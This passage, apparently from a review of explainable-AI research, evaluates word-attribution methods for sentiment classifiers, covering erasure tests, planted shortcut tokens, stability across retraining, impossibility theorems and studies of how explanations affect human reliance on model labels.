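Zafar and colleagues then gave the classifier new, random final layers and repeated the test. Every method still beat random order, and SHAP needed only about half as many erasures. Even with random final layers, some words affect the classifier's output more than others, and SHAP can find those words. A good erasure score therefore doesn't show that the classifier has learned anything about sentiment.

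Some researchers try to avoid the holes left by cutting the top-ranked words. They set each token's vector to zero at random, so that a token with a score of 0.9 survives 90% of the time. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this test can favor methods that give higher scores on average. A method whose scores average 0.8 keeps four fifths of the text and one whose scores average 0.2 keeps a fifth, so the first can look better at preserving the output merely because it keeps more text. They correct for this by raising each method's scores to whatever power brings the average to a common target, and they tested the correction on the generative models Llama and Mistral. It makes the comparison fairer, but the model still receives sentences with some words zeroed out, so the original objection partly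 stands.

### Planted shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues took a different approach. They trained a classifier to use a known shortcut, then checked whether attribution methods could find it. They invented tokens that occur nowhere in ordinary text, such as "#0" and "#1", and planted three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token.** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context.** "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
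- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

The last two resemble real shortcuts more closely. A "3" says nothing about a film unless "out of 10" follows it.

To make each planted example, the researchers took a random review, inserted the tokens at random positions, and set the label by the rule, regardless of the review's content. These examples increased the size of the training set by 20%. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single special tokens into some ordinary reviews without changing the label, so that the model could not rely on the presence of any one special token.

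They then confirmed that the BERT models used the shortcut. These models labeled at least 99.7% of texts correctly in a test where every text contained a shortcut. Models trained only on the original data got 50% of those texts right, the same as guessing, so nothing else in the texts could have revealed the label. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by less than one percentage point.

The researchers knew which tokens decided the label, so they could grade each method without erasing any tokens. Precision is the share of the shortcut's tokens that appear at the top of the ranking (the top one for a single-token shortcut, the top two for the others). The table shows precision for BERT.

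| Method | SST-2: single | SST-2: context | SST-2: order | IMDB: single | IMDB: context | IMDB: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
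| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

The length of the gradient, one of the crudest measures, did best. The first and last rows differ only in how the software reduces each token's gradients to one number. Integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline, despite their mathematical guarantees. Precision on the SST-2 ordered pair fell from 0.71 to 0.14 when a padding token replaced the mask token.

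A second metric, mean rank, measures how far down the list a developer has to read to find the whole shortcut. On a third dataset, of toxic comments on Wikipedia, the mean rank was one or two tokens with gradient length and 48 to 72 with the average gradient.

These results did not carry over to an older recurrent network, where gradient-times-input found every single-token shortcut and gradient length found only about half of the tokens in the two-token ones. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry each vector past a layer as well as through it, make its gradients less noisy. They trained one model per setting, so we don't know how much the figures would vary between training runs. The planted tokens always decided the label and had no other meaning. A rating such as "3 out of 10" may be harder to find because the rest of the review also affects the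 prediction.

These results help interpret the rankings of the word "eastwood", which gradient length had placed highest in its sentence and gradient-times-input and LIME had placed lowest. A word that counts strongly against the label can rank first by gradient length, which ignores whether the effect is positive or negative, and last by a measure that keeps the sign. A developer who suspects that the classifier has learned something about Clint Eastwood has good reason to take the gradient length seriously, and can test whether the name counts for or against the label by replacing it with another actor's and running the classifier again.

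A firm can use the same protocol on its own reviews by having an engineer plant a shortcut and checking whether the explanation tool finds it. If the tool misses it, the firm has no reason to expect the tool to find accidental shortcuts.

### Biases of the methods themselves

Some attribution methods tend to favour certain positions or kinds of token regardless of the text's content. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested for this bias by training BERT and ModernBERT on texts with nothing to learn. In one of their datasets, each text was a random string of 20 full stops and commas with a random label. As expected, the classifiers performed at chance level. For each of ten training runs, they recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked first in 1,000 test texts. An unbiased method should rank each of the 20 positions first about equally often.

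They measured departure from an even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. For BERT, plain gradients had the largest position bias, between 0.39 and 0.53 on the three artificial datasets, while integrated gradients scored between 0.11 and 0.23. For ModernBERT on the strings of full stops and commas, plain gradients gave much more weight to the start of the text. Integrated gradients spread weight more evenly across positions but gave more to full stops than to commas. On average, ModernBERT's explanations had no more position bias than BERT's, and less on two of the three datasets, but they had more bias towards particular tokens.

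The model and the random numbers used in training can cause some of this bias. But different methods gave different patterns for the same trained model, so part of the bias must come from the methods. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal the bias. Both were close to zero for every method because no token affected the output much.

These figures probably overstate the problem for most reviews, because a working sentiment classifier gives an attribution method more signal to find. The same researchers trained both models to recognise statements about cause and effect, and both models did so almost perfectly. Each text had three sentences, and the researchers tested all six orders. BERT's explanations favoured the last sentence only slightly. The bias was stronger in texts without causal statements, which had no telling word to highlight. This kind of bias matters most for lukewarm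 messages like "The room was not bad".

In these experiments, the method that differed most from the others was usually also the most biased. But running several methods and discarding the one that disagrees with the rest could remove an accurate one. In the test with planted shortcuts, gradient length nearly always found the shortcut, yet this rule could have discarded it in favor of the methods that missed the shortcut most often.

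### An impossibility result

A manager may not be able to answer their question from a score, even if it is calculated correctly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the model's average output at the baseline. It is linear if, when a model just adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function.

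Two classifiers with a single input *x* can receive the same explanation but respond differently when *x* changes. In this example, the baseline is *x* = 0 and the case to explain is *x* = 1. Classifier A returns log-odds equal to *x*. Classifier B's log-odds start at 0, rise twice as fast to 1.5 at *x* = 0.75, and then fall at the same rate. Both classifiers return 0 at the baseline and 1 at *x* = 1, so any complete method must give *x* a score of +1 for both. But if *x* increases to 1.1, A's output rises to 1.1 and B's falls to 0.8. A user who takes the positive score to mean that increasing *x* raises the output will be wrong about B.

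Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such a pair always exists under fairly mild assumptions. The input must be able to take a range of values around the case in question, the baseline must include values outside that range, and the model must belong to a class flexible enough to contain bent lines like B's. Neural networks of reasonable size do. Then, for any behaviour near the case and any score, some model in the class has both. Any rule for inferring the behaviour from the scores alone therefore satisfies

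specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rule's guaranteed chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is its guaranteed chance of not reporting it when it is absent. A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule can promise a better combination. (A later paper describes the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. That is a mistake, since SHAP has both.)

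This describes the worst case, and real networks might behave better. The team therefore trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image collections. They tested whether the scores could be used to tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the model was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

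None of the experiments used text, and the proof assumes inputs that vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to inputs with more than a few possible values, but a word in a review is usually just present or absent. Still, the same mismatch between a word's score and the model's behaviour appeared in "not bad", where "bad" had a negative Shapley value although deleting it lowered the log-odds.

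The theorem leaves several things possible. Attribution does reveal the behaviour of a linear model. Gradients correctly describe the effect of very small changes. And anyone who can run the model can test the behaviour directly. To find out whether a model ever responds to changes in one input by more than *ε*, a user can try *n* random changes of size up to *δ*. If the output never changes more than *L* times as fast as the input, the chance of detecting a response is at least

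1 − (1 − 2*ε* / *Lδ*)ⁿ

With *ε* = 0.01, *δ* = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five tries give a 92% chance. The number needed grows quickly when inputs act together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for ten inputs.

Questions about wording often take less computation to answer, since checking a single edit takes one run. Sarpong and Commey make the related point in their survey that many apparent failures of attribution arise because someone used a method to answer a question it was not designed for.

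### Retraining the same classifier

Stability is how far an explanation stays the same when the firm retrains the model or someone rewords the text. Retraining involves chance even on the same data, because the new classification layer starts from random weights, the training texts arrive in random order, and dropout switches off random parts of the network at each step. A number called the seed determines all these random choices.

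Zafar and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of their final layers. The classifiers in each pair agreed on the vast majority of labels. When they agreed, the researchers compared the top quarter of tokens in each classifier's importance ranking and divided the number of shared tokens by the number that appeared in either. With BERT and SHAP, this overlap was 0.57 on financial headlines, 0.63 on SST-2 and 0.68 on IMDB. An overlap of 0.57 means that if each explanation highlights ten words, about seven are the same, compared with two or three by chance. A customer and an auditor could still receive noticeably different explanations of the same label.

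Overlap can be high even when one classifier's final layers are random. Across four datasets and four models, plain gradients had an average overlap of 0.68 between the two trained classifiers, and 0.69 between a trained classifier and one with random final layers. SHAP's overlap fell from 0.65 to 0.29 in the same comparison. The classifiers with random final layers kept the encoder, so some overlap is expected. Still, a manager could mistake the gradients' high overlap for evidence that the classifier has learned stable reasons.

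Comparing two models gives only a rough idea of how much explanations vary. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) argued that researchers should describe the whole distribution of explanations across equally accurate models. They fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, to separate news from opinion articles. The resulting models were similarly accurate, but their explanations varied. A simpler model based on linguistic features gave the same explanation every time but was somewhat less accurate.

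Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, followed this up with 200 fine-tuned models per task, each with a different seed. They kept a subset whose accuracy did not differ significantly, and used only texts that all of these models labelled alike. They explained each prediction with layer-wise relevance propagation, which involves no random sampling, so any variation had to start with the training. Then they correlated each model's word scores with the average scores of all the others:

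stability = average over *i* of corr(*e*ᵢ, mean of all *e*ⱼ with *j* ≠ *i*)

Here *e*ᵢ is the list of word scores from model *i*. Identical explanations give 1 and random ones give about 0.

Their easiest task used ten-word sentences containing either "John" or "James", and the name determined the label. All 100 models they compared were perfectly accurate, and the models' explanations agreed almost perfectly, with high scores only for the name. Stability fell slightly when the researchers shuffled the words of each sentence before training.

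They then replaced "James" with a random word, so that the second class was recognisable only by the absence of "John". The models were still perfectly accurate, but stability for that class fell to about 0.7. This figure slightly overstates how well the explanations agree across models. If each model's scores consist of a shared pattern plus independent noise, a correlation of 0.7 with the average corresponds to about 0.5 between any two models.

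The models' level of agreement is also odd, since the text contained no word that could serve as a reason. The highest average scores tended to fall at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. Explanations can therefore be fairly stable without pointing to anything that determined the label. If a classifier sorting a hotel's inbox treats a message as routine because it does not mention a refund, no highlight can show this, and the software will highlight something else.

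The last experiment used real texts. One set of models sorted research abstracts into astrophysics and number theory with 99.8% accuracy, and another sorted French news articles into information and opinion with about 96%. Explanations were significantly less stable for the news articles. Loncour and colleagues think this is because the two sciences have distinctive vocabularies, while recognising an opinion depends more on how words relate to each other. But the articles were also longer and in another language, which could also explain the difference. If Loncour and colleagues are right, explanations for customer messages should be more stable when the messages use plain words like "refund" than when they use irony or faint praise.

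A firm can get somewhat more stable explanations by highlighting sentences instead of words. *More Than Words* (2021) used SHAP to score the sentences in IMDB reviews, and in 53% of cases exactly the same sentences made up the top quarter for two equivalent BERT models. Sentence-level explanations were usually more stable than token-level ones, though not for every model and dataset. However, when a whole sentence is highlighted, the agent has to work out which part of it mattered.

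### Rewording and rival methods

A guest who writes "The bathroom was filthy" would expect much the same explanation as one who writes "The bathroom was dirty". There is less good evidence on the effect of rewording than on the effect of retraining. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced words with synonyms at a rate of 20% and computed SHAP scores for BERT. Their stability score fell by 14% on the SST-2 test texts and 10% on IMDB. But the score measures how similar the explanations are for different texts with the same label. It was only 0.11 on SST-2 before the replacements, as one would expect for unrelated reviews. A firm needs to know how much the explanation of a single message changes when that message is reworded. An engineer can measure that on a few hundred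 messages, and should also check whether the rewording changed the model's predicted probability.

The explanation also changes when the firm switches to another attribution method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. Almost none compared the raw scores, because the scales differ between methods.

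The researchers then compared six explanation methods on several kinds of data. For text, they used a recurrent network that sorted AG News items by topic, and compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average item. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words had the same rank under both. Chance alone would give about one in 44. The test is strict, because a word ranked third by one method and fourth by the other counts as a disagreement. Some pairs agreed more on which words were in the top 11, regardless of order, and gradients and gradient-times-input shared 61% of them. The figures might be different for BERT.

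In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners what they did when explanation methods disagreed. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Some disagreement is also legitimate, as it was when deletion and Shapley values differed over "bad".

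### Is the variation an error?

When equally accurate classifiers get different explanations, the explanation method may be unreliable, or the classifiers may work differently. For example, suppose two classifiers read a review containing both "dirty" and "filthy" (the log-odds are illustrative).

| Words present | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| dirty | −3 | −0.5 |
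| filthy | −0.5 | −3 |
| both | −3.2 | −3.2 |

Models A and B give the full review the same label with the same confidence. But the Shapley value of "dirty" is −2.85 for A and −0.35 for B, and the values for "filthy" are reversed. Deleting "dirty" confirms that both explanations are right, because it raises A's log-odds to −0.5 and B's only to −3.

This weakens one common argument against attribution methods. Sundararajan and colleagues required that two models get the same explanation if their outputs match for every possible input. The retraining experiments apply this standard to models that only agree on most test labels. Such models may respond quite differently when a word is removed from a text, and SHAP measures that response. Jacovi and Goldberg list "same predictions, same reasoning" among the assumptions behind tests of faithfulness, without endorsing it. *Signal or noise?*, a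 study of neural networks that analyse electrocardiograms, found an average correlation of only 0.52 between explanations of models trained with different random seeds. It suggests that training had probably led to different but equally valid internal representations.

The methods still cause some of the variation. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) compared explanations of ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. Its own method gave more consistent scores across the ten than gradient-based methods did. Since every method was applied to the same models, the extra variation must come from the gradient methods, unless the steadier method overlooks real differences. An engineer can check by deleting the disputed word from the input and rerunning each model. The models differ if their outputs change differently, but if the outputs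 change alike after this and other edits, the method is probably at fault.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when two features carry the same information, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature without ties. Suppose one training run produces a model that relies more on "dirty" and another produces a model that relies more on "filthy". A complete ranking has to put one word ahead of the other. If it uses the same order for both models, it is unfaithful to one of them, and if it changes the order, it is unstable. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

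They recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models, which would give "dirty" and "filthy" equal scores. This suits a chart of top drivers, where a manager wants to know what guests complain about rather than which synonym scored higher in one training run. Fine-tuning is cheap enough for most firms to do this. But for a single message, the average describes 25 models when only one of them assigned the message to a queue. The averaged explanation would describe the decision only if the firm had all 25 models score the message and routed it by their average.

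It is often simpler to give a less precise explanation. If the software treats "dirty" and "filthy" as one item, the pair scores −3.2 for both classifiers. An agent can then correctly tell the guest that the words about cleanliness lowered the score, whichever model was used. The explanation will still be correct after the next retraining if the new model treats the pair the same way.

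## Reliance: what explanations do to people's decisions

An agent who sees "dirty" highlighted in a complaint may accept the classifier's label more readily, even when the label is wrong. This can happen whether the highlight is faithful or false but convincing. Researchers test whether explanations improve decisions by giving people a task and a model's advice, showing an explanation to only some of the people, and counting the correct decisions in each group.

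### Appropriate reliance

People are usually said to rely on a model appropriately when they accept its correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is underreliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) measures overreliance as the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts. If a classifier mislabels ten messages and a person accepts eight of those labels, overreliance is 80%. Someone who chose between "positive" and "negative" by tossing a coin would score 50% on average, which is one reason the researchers chose a task with more than two possible answers.

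Under this definition, whether reliance was appropriate depends on how the decision turned out. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that two loan applications can be identical in every recorded detail and get the same recommendation, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults. A credit officer who followed the model both times would then have relied on it appropriately only once. Fok and Weld would instead judge reliance by whether the officer followed the model or their own judgment according to which was more likely to be right, given what the officer knew at the time.

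Reliance is also hard to tell from coincidence, because an agent who agrees with a wrong label might have made the same mistake alone. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) therefore recorded people's answers before and after the advice. For each of 12 pictures, the 274 participants named the species of bird, saw a model's suggestion, and could then change their answer. The model was right on 7 pictures. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw SHAP highlights, similar pictures from the training data, or both.

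| Shown with the suggestion | Switched from a wrong answer to correct advice | Kept a correct answer against wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Highlights | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Similar pictures | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

No kind of explanation did better than the suggestion alone. The similar pictures seemed to help people predict what the model would suggest, but they also made people more likely to give up a correct answer for a wrong one. A hotel that shows its agents similar past complaints next to each label might see the same effect.

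A firm that pays people to check a model wants the two together to be more accurate than either alone. Researchers call this complementary performance, and many studies that found explanations helpful did not show it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, cite an experiment on telling fake hotel reviews from real ones. People alone classified 51.1% correctly, the model 87.0%, and people with the model's help 74.6%. The help made people more accurate, but they were still less accurate than the model alone. When a model is this far ahead, even a bad explanation will raise people's accuracy if it makes them agree with the model more often.

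### Highlights on beer and book reviews

Bansal and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which people and the model were about equally good at the tasks. They recruited 1,626 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In two of the three tasks, participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were mostly positive or negative. In the third, they answered multiple-choice logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

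For each review task, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa and chose 50 unambiguous reviews, of which it labelled 42 correctly and 8 incorrectly. That is an accuracy of 84%. About 100 people in each condition labelled all 50 reviews and learned after each one whether they were right. They earned five cents per correct answer and a bonus for an accuracy above 90%, which they could not reach by simply copying the model. The conditions were:

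- no help from the model
- the model's label and its confidence
- label, confidence and LIME highlights for the predicted label
- the same, plus highlights in a second colour for the opposite label
- an adaptive version, which highlighted words for the opposite label only when the model's confidence was below its median
- the adaptive version with phrases chosen by a researcher instead of LIME

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. With the model's label and confidence they reached 89%, better than either the people or the model alone. With highlights for the predicted label they reached 88%, which was not a statistically significant difference from 89%. Compared with people working unaided, the label and confidence raised accuracy by 2.2% on the book reviews and by 20.1% on the LSAT questions. No type of explanation, including phrases chosen by a researcher, was significantly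 better than showing the confidence alone in any of the three tasks.

The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. With 42 correct labels and 8 wrong ones, a gain of one percentage point on the 42 offsets a loss of about five points on the 8. A firm might not accept that trade if the wrong labels include urgent complaints that the classifier scored as harmless.

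Highlights usually increased overreliance, but the book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about a book review, people who saw highlights for the predicted label did 5% better than those who saw only the model's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the model's mistakes on books were obvious, so people learned to trust it less. One participant reported giving up on the model's advice after two incorrect answers.

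Confidence was a hard baseline to beat because it predicted the model's errors well. In each review task, seven of the eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews with the lowest confidence. A person who accepted the model's label on the other 25 would get 24 right. If the same person judged the 25 low-confidence beer reviews without the model's help, at the usual accuracy of 82%, the total would be 44.5 out of 50, or 89%. The actual teams achieved the same accuracy, though the low-confidence reviews may also be harder for people.

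Some participants used a rule like this, and those who named a cutoff for the beer reviews put it at 83% on average. RoBERTa's original confidence scores did not match how often it was right, so the researchers corrected them before showing them to participants. A firm that displays raw scores can't assume its agents will get the same benefit.

The study measured accuracy, but highlights may also save time. Among participants who mentioned using the explanations, 27% for beer reviews and 32% for book reviews said the explanations helped them read faster. This could save a service department money, as long as agents don't stop reading too early and miss a complaint at the end. The experiment also left out ambiguous reviews, so we can learn little from it about messages like "The room was not bad", and its participants were not professionals who answer to customers.

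### Too much reliance or the wrong cases

If people accept too many wrong labels, the obvious remedy is to make them more sceptical. But a sceptical agent may reject correct labels too. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the amount of reliance from the choice of cases. They define

reliance level = P(final answer = model's answer | model's answer ≠ person's own answer)

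and compare a person with an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the two answers as well as the information allows.

Suppose an agent and a classifier disagree about 100 messages, and the classifier is right about 60 of them and the agent about the other 40. An ideal reader who could always tell which was right would follow the classifier 60 times and make 100 correct decisions. The agent follows it 70 times, 48 times when it is right and 22 times when it is wrong, and makes 66 correct decisions. Anyone who follows the classifier 70 times must accept at least 10 wrong labels, so the best possible result at that level of reliance is 90. The agent therefore loses 10 correct decisions by relying on the classifier too often and another 24 by relying on it in the wrong cases.

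Guo and colleagues express both losses as fractions of what the team could gain:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / Δ

Here *R* is the ideal score (100), *R*ₘ is the best score possible at the person's actual reliance level (90), and *B* is the person's score (66). Δ is the difference between the ideal score and the score of the better partner working alone, 100 − 60 = 40. The reliance loss is 0.25 and the discrimination loss is 0.60, so the team has achieved only 15% of the possible improvement.

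When Guo and colleagues applied this to Bansal and colleagues' data, they found that people relied on the model too much, but that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following the model on the wrong questions, and no type of explanation significantly reduced it. The reanalysis covers only the LSAT task, where the explanations were short written arguments. Guo and colleagues left out the reviews, where the explanations were highlighted words, because the main conclusions had been the same, but the losses may not divide the same way there.

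They also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews. People who learned the model's overall accuracy made better decisions than people who saw a heatmap of important words. The two groups lost about the same amount through too much or too little reliance, but those who knew the accuracy were better at choosing when to follow the model. A manager who tells agents to "trust the system less" may therefore achieve little unless the agents can also tell which labels to doubt.

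### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the risk of accepting a wrong one. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. They tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with the help of a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a line drawn from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the line went through a wall.

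The line showing the AI's route made no clear difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50, where solving the puzzle takes much longer than following a line, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. When the AI gave the same route in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong answers than with the line, and about as many as with no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

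These results show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but the line in a maze is an unusual explanation because anyone who follows it can see whether the answer is right. A highlighted word shows at most what the classifier responded to. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps a person and a model make better decisions together than either would alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer.

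They support this with a table of 29 experiments from published studies. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of them, and in all five the human-AI team did better than either the person or the AI alone. The team did not do so in 21 of the other 24. The remaining three include Bansal and colleagues' review and LSAT experiments, where teams did well but confidence scores alone also worked.

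The table is weaker evidence than it looks. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were published. They also count a quiz experiment among the five successes, but Bansal and colleagues, including Weld, had earlier listed it among the studies in which the team did not beat the model. The maze experiments are better evidence because Vasconcelos and colleagues varied how much effort checking took and predicted most of the effects in advance.

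Fok and Weld also conclude that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it helps someone check the answer. Suppose a highlight takes an agent to the sentence in which a guest reports a fire hazard. The agent can act on that sentence even if the classifier used something else. But an engineer who wants to repair the classifier still needs to know what it used.

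### One review and ten thousand

Fok and Weld's example shows why highlights do little to help people judge sentiment. A film review begins with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. The model labels it positive and highlights the praise. Someone who checks only the highlight will see positive words and agree with the wrong label. To notice the mistake, they have to read the rest of the review, and anyone who does that can judge the sentiment without the model.

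Reading is also quick. Participants in the beer and book experiment took about 17 seconds per review, and Vasconcelos and colleagues give the sentiment of a tweet as an example of something people can easily judge themselves. The hotel agent can read "The room was not bad" at least as quickly as a bar chart of its Shapley values. Both accounts therefore fit the finding that highlights added nothing to confidence, but both came after that finding, so it does not independently confirm them.

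Highlights can be more useful when the question is narrower and the text is longer. If a classifier labels a four-page complaint as asking for a refund and highlights the sentence that does so, the agent can confirm the label in seconds. But no highlight can prove that a complaint doesn't ask for a refund, so the agent has to read all four pages to confirm that label. A highlight may also expose an obvious fault. An agent who sees that a classifier relied on "3 out of 10" in a message about last year's stay has good reason to ignore the label, but still has to read the message because the label might be right by luck.

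Reading 10,000 reviews at 17 seconds each would take 47 hours, and a firm willing to spend that time would not need the classifier. Highlighting words does not solve the problem, because someone would still have to look at every review. A chart of top drivers is quick to read, but a manager cannot use it to verify that 70% of the guests were satisfied. The manager sees plausible drivers such as "breakfast" and "noise" but does not learn how many labels are wrong.

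The manager can check a total by reading a random sample of the reviews, without an explanation of any single prediction. Reading 400 reviews takes just under two hours. If 26 of the 400 labels are wrong, the error rate for the whole set is probably between 4% and 9%. The sample also shows whether the errors mostly go in one direction, which would distort the total.

Routing falls between these cases. An agent could check each label by reading the message, but by the time someone opens the guest's message in the ordinary queue, it has already been delayed. An explanation attached to the message cannot prevent overreliance if no one looks at the explanation before the software acts.

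### Professionals and opaque tools

Most of these experiments used online workers who would never see the consequences of their decisions. Professionals know more and have more at stake, but they also have less time. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) examines three departments of a large American hospital where radiologists used AI tools to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and determine bone age. In all three departments, the tools often disagreed with the radiologist's first judgement and gave no reasons, which made the radiologists less certain.

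Only the lung cancer specialists regularly combined the tool's results with their own judgement. They compared the results with what they already knew and reconciled the two when they differed, which Lebovitz and colleagues call interrogation practices. This took considerable effort from people who were already overworked. In the other two departments, radiologists either routinely ignored the tool or accepted its results without much reflection. The tools were opaque in all three departments, so opacity alone did not determine how people used them.

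*Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that designers should let medical practitioners understand how a model reaches its recommendations, so that they can compare their own judgements with its reasoning and improve. The lung cancer specialists managed some of this even with an opaque tool, though it took them extra time. A credit officer who has read the news item that a classifier scored could question the score in a similar way. A marketing manager who sees only a dashboard total for 10,000 reviews has no prior judgement to compare it with, unless someone draws a sample of the reviews.

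Judging by its title, *Explainable Sentiment Analysis Application for Social Media Crisis Management in Retail* (Cirqueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2020) is the study closest to the question of how explanations affect marketing analysts' decisions, but no analysts took part in it. The researchers imagined a retailer facing angry tweets about a new electronic product. They trained a small neural network, not a transformer, on 1,467 tweets and explained its labels with LIME and SHAP. In one tweet, a customer complained that a new phone came without the latest software, and the words with the most negative scores included "without", "stupid" and "software". The researchers suggest that this would point an analyst to the problem, though the analyst could also find it by reading the tweet.

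To estimate how much confidence users would have in the explanations, Cirqueira and colleagues deleted words in order of importance and counted how many deletions it took to change the label. It took one or two on average, compared with two to four when they deleted words at random. This erasure test, similar to those researchers use to assess faithfulness, provides evidence about the network and the explanation methods, but not about whether an analyst would trust them or make better decisions. They also tested a list of the most important words across all tweets, similar to a chart of top drivers, and found that deleting those words harmed the classifier no more than deleting random ones. Cirqueira and colleagues call for experiments with real users.

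### What finance managers say they want

Surveys suggest that managers strongly want explanations. In February 2026, the research firm IDC surveyed 2,275 senior finance decision makers and influencers in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. *Finance leaders demand AI transparency as 71 percent reject unexplained decisions* (2026), an announcement by the accounting software company Sage, reports that 71% would reject a tool with 99% accuracy if it gave no reasons for its output. In *As AI expands, finance leaders demand transparency*, Davison (2026) reports that 71% also said a move to "glass box" design would strongly or critically improve a supplier's standing with them. Sage sponsored the research and promotes transparency as a feature of its own products, so it benefits if customers believe these results.

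Respondents lose nothing by rejecting an imaginary tool. In practice, the alternative might be a readable model that makes more mistakes. On 10,000 financial news sentences, a tool with 99% accuracy would make 100 errors, while a word list with the 84.3% accuracy that Rizinski and colleagues measured for their combined lexicon would make 1,570. Some respondents might still prefer the word list. Others may have doubted that an opaque tool would really be 99% accurate, which would be a reasonable doubt about a supplier's claim.

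Other surveys suggest that finance departments use tools they do not fully trust. In a survey commissioned by the software company Maximor AI and reported by the trade publication CFO Dive, 88% of chief financial officers already used at least one AI agent in accounting and finance. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Agentic AI is handling more finance work, but can CFOs trust it?*, 79% of finance chiefs said that such agents handled at least a quarter of their accounting and finance work, although 86% said that their teams had encountered inaccurate or invented data. The surveys had different respondents and questions, so they do not prove that the same managers act against their stated views. But they show that finance departments use AI despite errors and incomplete trust.

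The wording of a question also affects how important explanations appear. For Zuora's *AI in Finance*, the Harris Poll asked more than 300 finance and accounting decision makers about the biggest gaps between AI's promise and its results. A third named the inability to audit or explain results, and 41% named difficulty fitting AI outputs into their work. Zuora sells billing and finance software, so it too has an interest in the answers.

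People can also value explanations that do not improve their decisions. In Bansal and colleagues' beer experiment, 53% of participants found the researcher's phrases useful, compared with 38% for LIME's highlights in the same adaptive format. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. A team that pilots a tool only by asking agents whether they like the highlights could therefore recommend one that makes no difference to their work.

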